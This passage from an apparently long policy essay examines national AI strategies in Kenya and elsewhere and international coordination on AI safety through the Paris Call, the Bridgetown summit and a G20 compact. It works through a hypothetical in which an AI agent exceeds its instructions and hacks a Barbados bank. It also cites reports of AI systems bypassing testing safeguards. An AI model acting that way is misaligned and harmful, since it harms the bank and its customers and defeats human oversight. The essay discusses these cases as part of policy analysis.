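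The drafting process gives some support to the suspicion that outsiders' priorities took over. The drafters ranked groups by their interest in the strategy and their influence over it. Donors and other investors "must be involved", as must developers and researchers. Citizens, whom the drafters classed as customers, were to be "involved periodically". Of the 24 people in the working group, four worked for GIZ, one for TBI and one for Microsoft, and none represented a trade union.

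But the same donors and working group produced the plans on data, so their presence can't explain why data sovereignty did well and annotators' conditions didn't. Data sovereignty had powerful domestic supporters, including Kenyan companies that want to build data centres, while better pay for annotators would raise the price of a service Kenya exports. Obia's comparison also suggests that donors aren't the explanation. He names six strategies in which outside agencies took part, and one of them mentions annotators' situation, compared with none of the other eight.

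Kenya's government has since changed course. In 2026 the information ministry published a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies, open for public comment until 4 August. According to ITWeb Africa, it would require written contracts, access to mental health care and disclosure of pay, and would compare wages with international rates. These duties would also apply to the foreign companies that commission the work. Workers had taken Meta to court in Kenya before the strategy came out. The Court of Appeal rejected the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction, and a separate ruling ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological support.

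The draft came little more than a year after the strategy, so whatever kept the issue out in 2025 didn't do so for long. Pressure from workers and judges may have helped to change the ministry's mind but can't be the whole explanation, because the court cases were already under way when the strategy's drafters included no project for these workers. But *Kenya's AI Bill must put workers at the centre*, an opinion article in The Standard, complains that the country's AI bill covers transparency, oversight and risk classification but has no enforceable labour protections. A law that classifies finished AI systems by risk, as the EU's does, doesn't naturally cover the people who help to make them. If the bill's drafters took that structure from abroad, the bill would be a more plausible case of crowding out than the strategy is.

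### What consultation costs

Two features of Kenya's procedure probably helped. The drafters consulted people before they had a finished text, whereas Zambia's minister announced a complete strategy before his officials had begun talks with stakeholders. The Kenyan drafters also published what they heard, including criticism of donors and technology companies. Neither step guarantees that a concern will lead to a project, but that is unlikely to happen if officials never hear or record the concern.

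Kenya's AI strategy was drafted and checked over eleven meetings, besides interviews, focus groups, town halls and a survey. The drafters held three workshops with a large group, whose members elected a working group. The working group met six times, and two more workshops checked the result. The strategy doesn't give a total cost. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a non-profit network, ran the project and led the town halls, and foreign donors backed the process. Without this outside help, Kenyans might have had fewer meetings at which to object to foreign influence.

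Consultation on a national AI strategy reaches a limited public. The Global Center on AI Governance warns that only small elite groups in African countries know about the effects of new technologies and take part in discussions about them. Content moderators working night shifts for outsourcing companies are unlikely to attend a town hall at an innovation hub, and they got a hearing in the courts that the strategy process didn't give them.

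Public hearings on the Chilean government's EU-style AI bill gave Chileans a way to resist a borrowed law, but the country still has no general AI law. People who need protection from a bad credit-scoring system may reasonably prefer an imperfect imported law to several more years of discussion.

Brazil's bill has kept more local priorities, such as payment for writers and publishers, but in November 2026 it had still not become law, almost two years after the Senate passed it. Much of that delay came from negotiation between the two chambers, so it shouldn't be attributed to consultation alone.

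### When borrowing adds a risk

A foreign text can also alert local drafters to risks they would have missed. Nyaaba and colleagues quote a passage from Ghana's strategy which says that training in AI ethics should go beyond data protection and cybersecurity to other subjects in the UNESCO Recommendation, including environmental sustainability, the protection of culture, fairness, inclusion and the future of work. They rightly object that the strategy never turns this list into rules for schools, but the list at least gives teachers something to hold the government to.

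Kenya's strategy contains two likely examples of borrowing. The government plans a national AI risk and safety institute, and the strategy's review of foreign policies describes how Britain's 2023 safety summit promoted such institutes. The government also plans compulsory "ethical impact assessments" for AI in the public sector, a term close to the name of a UNESCO tool. In both cases the drafters were also responding to people they had interviewed, who had asked for testing facilities and for a definition of AI safety that suited the Global South. Officials drew on the foreign models for an institution to propose in response.

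Leaders' public statements give another hint that outside influence on strategy-writing doesn't crowd out safety. Iluobe and Selvan rated the attention to safety in both the national strategy and leaders' statements for nine countries. The strategies, which ministries wrote with partners, rated higher than the leaders' own words in four countries (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) and lower only in South Africa. The difference may partly reflect length, since a strategy has more room than a speech and drafters tend to mention everything.

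Sometimes a government misses a local risk because it borrowed too little. In its 2024 strategy, the African Union warned that cooling data centres takes large amounts of fresh water, which threatens regions that are already short of it. Zambia, Egypt and Lesotho published their own strategies within months, and Zambia's government explicitly committed itself to the continental one. According to Obia, none of the three national strategies acknowledges AI's environmental impact. Kenya's does, and so does Senegal's, which proposes to add AI's impact to the country's environmental code.

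New Zealand has the best before-and-after evidence, and it contradicts the simple claim that borrowed framings crowd out local risks. When officials dropped the OECD's outline, they also cut the drafts' warnings about criminals, terrorists and hostile states, but kept Microsoft's forecast. Ministers kept the foreign material that supported what they already wanted to do, and the OECD outline they set aside had left more room to discuss risks.

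## What does this mean for international coordination on AI safety?

Coordination on AI safety means governments agree on tests, warnings or limits for advanced AI and carry them out together. Only the United States and China host frontier labs, so the strictest limits depend on them. But people use the labs' models almost everywhere, and a government that only buys AI still decides what it reports, tests and lets into the country, and how it votes. Few governments make much use of these powers in their national AI strategies.

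### What a country without a lab can contribute

The easiest way for countries without frontier labs to contribute is to report AI incidents. A model may fail first in a place where its developer never tested it, and the developer learns of the failure only if someone there records and reports it. Most of the African strategies that promise to monitor AI risks have no detailed method for assessing them. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments make hardly any commitments to work with other countries on longer-term risks, so even good national records might never be shared abroad.

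Governments can also test models in their own languages. Because safeguards are weaker in some languages, a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI points to test sets written with native speakers (summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). Such test sets require fluent speakers more than chips. This is the contribution that national AI strategies come closest to making, because governments such as Nigeria's already want models in local languages. But the strategies tend to treat languages as training data, as Ghana's does, and tests help only if developers run them. In September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of making AI safe and effective for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of neglected languages (Gibson 2026, *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language*). Their statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI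 speaks everyone's language*, includes the aim of getting developers to use the resulting benchmarks.

If a few countries agreed to inspect or limit large training runs, a developer could avoid these controls by renting chips in a data centre elsewhere. To detect this, the host country would have to know who was renting that much computing power and what for. Kenya's planned data centre rules cover where data is kept but not what the chips are training, and duties tied to training compute are rare outside the EU and South Korea. Very few countries could host a frontier training run, so this gap matters much more in the United Arab Emirates than in Malawi.

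Countries without frontier labs could also contribute through import and purchasing rules. Vietnam requires foreign providers to have a legal contact in the country, which gives officials someone to call when a high-risk system fails. Namibia, by contrast, has no rules for buying AI with public money.

Finally, every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Nearly all the votes in favour came from countries without a frontier lab. To use its vote well, a delegation needs someone who understands the proposal. The Dutch government is writing a separate strategy for AI diplomacy, but a ministry with only three people working on AI could hardly do the same.

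### Who takes part

The most technical forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China. Kenya was the only African founder, and Iluobe and Selvan say that only one African country takes part today.

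Kenya joined the network before it had an institute, and its March 2025 strategy still lists one as a plan. It nevertheless took part in the network's 2025 test of safeguards in ten languages. A country can therefore contribute usefully before it builds the institute that membership seems to require, but without permanent staff it probably won't have much say over what the network tests next.

The UN has two newer bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share lessons, so it can't bind anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica). That can't be literally true, because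 all 193 UNESCO members approved the agency's Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. He presumably meant smaller forums outside the UN.

On that reading the figure is still striking. Faveri and Bhasin found 75 states with no strategy published, drafted or promised at the end of 2025. Even if all 75 were among the newcomers, at least 36 others already had a strategy or were planning one:

111 − 75 = 36

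So writing a strategy had not brought those governments into international talks.

The most widely signed recent statement came from the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. Its 86 signatories included the United States and China, but it contained only voluntary initiatives, and critics called it too generic to protect the public (Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026)). The American delegation stood out there for opposing centralised regulation of AI (Common Dreams, 2026), so any statement it would accept was bound to require little of countries.

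Smaller groups of countries have asked for more. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites capable AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at its launch, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They want mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

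The Paris Call followed on 9 November. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format, and it names loss of control as a risk (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and six smaller companies signed, but Google and Meta did not. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks*, 2026).

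| Forum | Countries on record | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute network, at its founding | 9, plus the EU | Yes | No |
| India summit statement, February 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, at its launch in September 2026 | 20 | No | No |
| Paris Call, first list of signatories | 9 | No | No |
| Paris Call, two weeks later | 18 leaders | Not on the first list | Not on the first list |

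The United States' absence from Paris fits its objection to central rules. China's reasons are harder to establish, since its government has supported UN work on AI. Sierra Leone was the only African country on the first Paris list, and Bahrain was the only small island state. Cost must explain some of the gaps, since a government has to send people to Delhi, Geneva, New York and Paris in one year, and 13 Pacific island states had not started an AI strategy.

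### An AI agent breaks into a bank in Barbados

Two weeks after Paris, Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. When asked, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

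Suppose a company in a third country uses an American lab's agent to look for weaknesses in its own software, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and gets into the payment system of a bank in Bridgetown.

1. **The bank notices.** On Saturday morning, staff see transfers that nobody ordered. They shut the system down. If they wipe the machines to get customers back online quickly, they destroy the evidence.
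2. **Investigators identify an AI agent.** The logs show fast, varied commands from a rented server, but no model name. This is difficult even for a rich country. After a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the government could say only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).
3. **The bank tells the government.** A bank that fears a run on deposits has a reason to keep quiet. A British bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and Barbados would need some similar duty for its banks.
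4. **The government tells the developer.** Officials need the name of a person who answers on a Saturday. A sales contract might provide one, but neither the bank nor the government bought this agent.
5. **The developer finds the account.** It searches its records for activity at the right time, suspends the customer and checks whether the agent entered other systems. Only the developer can do this, just as only OpenAI could see what the group behind Ghana's election posts had typed into ChatGPT.
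6. **Other countries hear about it.** Barbados can warn its neighbours' central banks and cyber-response teams. If the EU's rules on serious incidents apply, the developer also reports to Brussels, and Barbados has to hope that someone there passes on what matters.

Mottley's kill switch would not have stopped this attack, because the agent was working from abroad on someone else's account. The switch would help if the bank's own AI system went wrong.

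The Paris Call tentatively addresses the last step. Its signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They suggest building on existing cybersecurity channels, which is sensible because those teams already know how to contact each other.

The order of the steps also matters. Imagine that each of the six has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If Barbados waits for the developer's findings before it warns anyone, the chance that the warning gets out is:

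0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If it warns its neighbours as soon as the bank reports, without knowing the cause, only three steps have to work (the first, the third and the last):

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The 80% is invented, but the comparison holds for any figure below 100%. A small country should send a rough warning first and work out which model was involved afterwards. An incident form that requires the model's name would prevent that.

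### Do shared templates make agreement easier?

If governments test AI and judge its risks in the same way, "safety travels with the technology", Guterres told the Global Dialogue (United Nations). Borrowed strategies have already done some of this work. If 93 countries each had their own scale for the severity of incidents, the number of pairs of scales to reconcile would be:

93 × 92 ÷ 2 = 4,278

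With one common scale, each country has to match only its own scale to the common one, which makes 93 matches in total. Most pairs of countries would never need to compare results, but a common scale saves work for any group that does.

Countries that share a vocabulary also share its faults. The UN panel's definition of AI reflects earlier wording from the OECD and the EU AI Act, Eryk Salvaggio writes in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He argues that each revision has further obscured the role of the people who design and build the systems, and that governments will repeat this problem in their policies. This seems a bigger danger for strategies than for laws, since laws usually specify separately who must do what. Shared terms can also hide differences in meaning. Kazakhstan's law defines an AI model as software for specialised tasks, so a Kazakh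 official and a European one could both report "a model incident" and mean different things.

The more serious objection is that a government may copy a commitment it can't carry out. Under the Paris Call, Sierra Leone and Britain both promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and support for evaluation, but Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. Something similar happened with labour treaties, which poorer countries ratified without then raising welfare spending.

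An empty promise does more harm in a reporting system than in most treaties. A country with nobody to record incidents sends in no reports, just like a country that has had no incidents. If other members assume that no reports means no incidents, they will be wrong about the places where models are least tested. The network could easily check whether members are able to respond by sending each one a test alert twice a year and publishing how many replied.

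Critics also warn that governments will lose interest in agendas that ignore local problems. Iluobe and Selvan call one form of this "governance dependency", in which rules made elsewhere govern African systems without reflecting African priorities. The evidence that this reduces support is suggestive at best. In the same week as the Paris Call, dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, signed a separate French-led declaration on protecting children from AI (The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026)). It drew far more governments than the nine on the first Paris list, perhaps because voters everywhere understand a danger to children, and perhaps also because it required less of the governments that signed.

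At Bridgetown, Mottley said that safety and inclusion go together, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people (Xinhua's Chinese-language report). This is a good argument for funding local testing, but a weaker one for all the other AI spending that a government might call inclusion.

*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, suggests that countries could keep local priorities in view by cooperating separately on farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity, instead of seeking one broad agreement. The paper bases this on 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, and finds that the four organizations complement each other more than they conflict. However, just over half of the documents come from the OECD, and the collection ends in March 2024. Ministries of health and agriculture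 could start cooperating sooner than heads of government, but loss of control over an advanced AI system doesn't belong to any of the five fields, unless cybersecurity officials take it on.

### What the United States and China offer

Both governments are courting countries without a lab. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as a package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health and farming. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can back them with loans and diplomacy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, presents this as a contest in which countries that can't get American technology will turn to America's rivals.

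In this offer, safety mostly means that the product is secure and adversaries can't get it. The American government leaves much of the rest to the companies. In September 2026, Trump brought together leading executives to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

China puts more weight on international bodies. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which passed by consensus in July 2024. A year later its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. The action plan China published at the time covers infrastructure, training, open-source models, risk testing and the sharing of information about threats. It presents safety together with development and respect for each state's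 sovereignty. A government that feels shut out of rule-making will find this approach attractive, but it does not protect citizens whose own police misuse facial recognition.

The kind of model a country is offered affects safety. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model has learned), so a ministry can run the model on its own computers and no foreign supplier can switch it off. But then no developer is watching for misuse, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, a danger the Paris Call mentions. If the ministry uses an American model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see an attack and suspend the account, as in step 5 of the Barbados example, but it can also suspend access for the whole country.

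A ministry could use both kinds of model, with an open one for confidential records and a hosted one for public information. It should ask both suppliers for the same terms: test results in local languages, notice of serious incidents anywhere in the world, access to the relevant logs, and help switching to a competitor.

### How smaller states could act together

Proposals for joint action by smaller states rest on different kinds of leverage, and some of it is weaker than it looks.

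Votes are the most plentiful form of influence these countries have. A bloc of 134 developing countries has taken part in UN negotiations on AI, where it was previously represented by Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc makes up about 69% of the General Assembly, enough for a two-thirds majority if its members, which include countries as different as Singapore and Malawi, voted together. Such votes can create a panel or a fund, but they can't make a company in California hand over its logs.

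Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposes to use markets instead. He argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets. France can say this as part of the EU. A small state has to join with others, and a simple example shows how that would work. Suppose 15 Caribbean governments each pay a developer $2 million a year, and they all demand a 24-hour emergency contact and notice of serious incidents, which would cost the developer $10 million a year:

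1 country: $2 million < $10 million, so the developer would rather lose the customer

15 countries: 15 × $2 million = $30 million > $10 million, so it is cheaper to comply

The group keeps its leverage as long as at least six members stay in, because five contracts are worth only as much as compliance costs. The developer could try to break up the group by offering ten members a discount. These figures are invented, and the argument holds only if the governments would really stop buying. That threat is more credible before a government signs a contract than after its tax office depends on the system.

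Participants in Bridgetown suggested shared regional pools of graphics chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool would let a region test and adapt open models, but not inspect closed frontier models. To inspect those, a region needs an agreement with the developer more than it needs chips, because the developer keeps the weights and decides what outside testers may see.

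The UN panel's November brief points to relying less on the labs as another source of leverage. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow systems for particular tasks or adapting open models with rented computing power and local data. A government with a working alternative can bargain harder. But even if the bank in Barbados ran only local software, an agent from abroad could still harm it.

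The Finnish and Norwegian call relies on persuasion. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded it (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*), and participants did urge support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A Caribbean summit thus took up the issue within two months of Northern European governments raising it. This looks like useful borrowing, though island states had their own reasons to worry about technology they can't switch off.

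### A global framework by late 2027?

At the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that can't implement the measures alone. The next day he told the Security Council that it also meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

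At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But a year is very short for an agreement among 193 states, and the formal call asks them only to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Help for poorer countries depends partly on a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which Guterres has proposed but governments would have to pay for.

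Britain is working on a smaller agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
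- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would help a country without a lab most, since it can't get that information by itself. Burnham is also offering other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. This is generous to a government with no testers of its own, but that government would then rely on British tests to judge frontier models, and those tests may not cover its languages or hospitals.

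The Compact needs the support of the United States and China (Krasodomski, 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*). Both are in the G20, which is the main advantage of this route over the Paris Call. Britain hopes to act as an honest broker between them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). It also wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Other governments may ask why they should accept guardrails that Britain hasn't yet made binding at home.

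Most countries without a frontier lab have no seat of their own at the G20, which has 19 member countries plus the EU and the African Union. African governments share a seat through the African Union, and the Caribbean and Pacific islands have none. Every country can take part in the UN process, but the two countries with frontier labs can ignore the result. Britain could partly make up for the G20's narrow membership by taking the standards its institute is drafting for the G20 to the UN's Global Dialogue before they are final. At the least, the two processes should share one incident form, because a ministry with three people working on AI might fill in one but probably not two.
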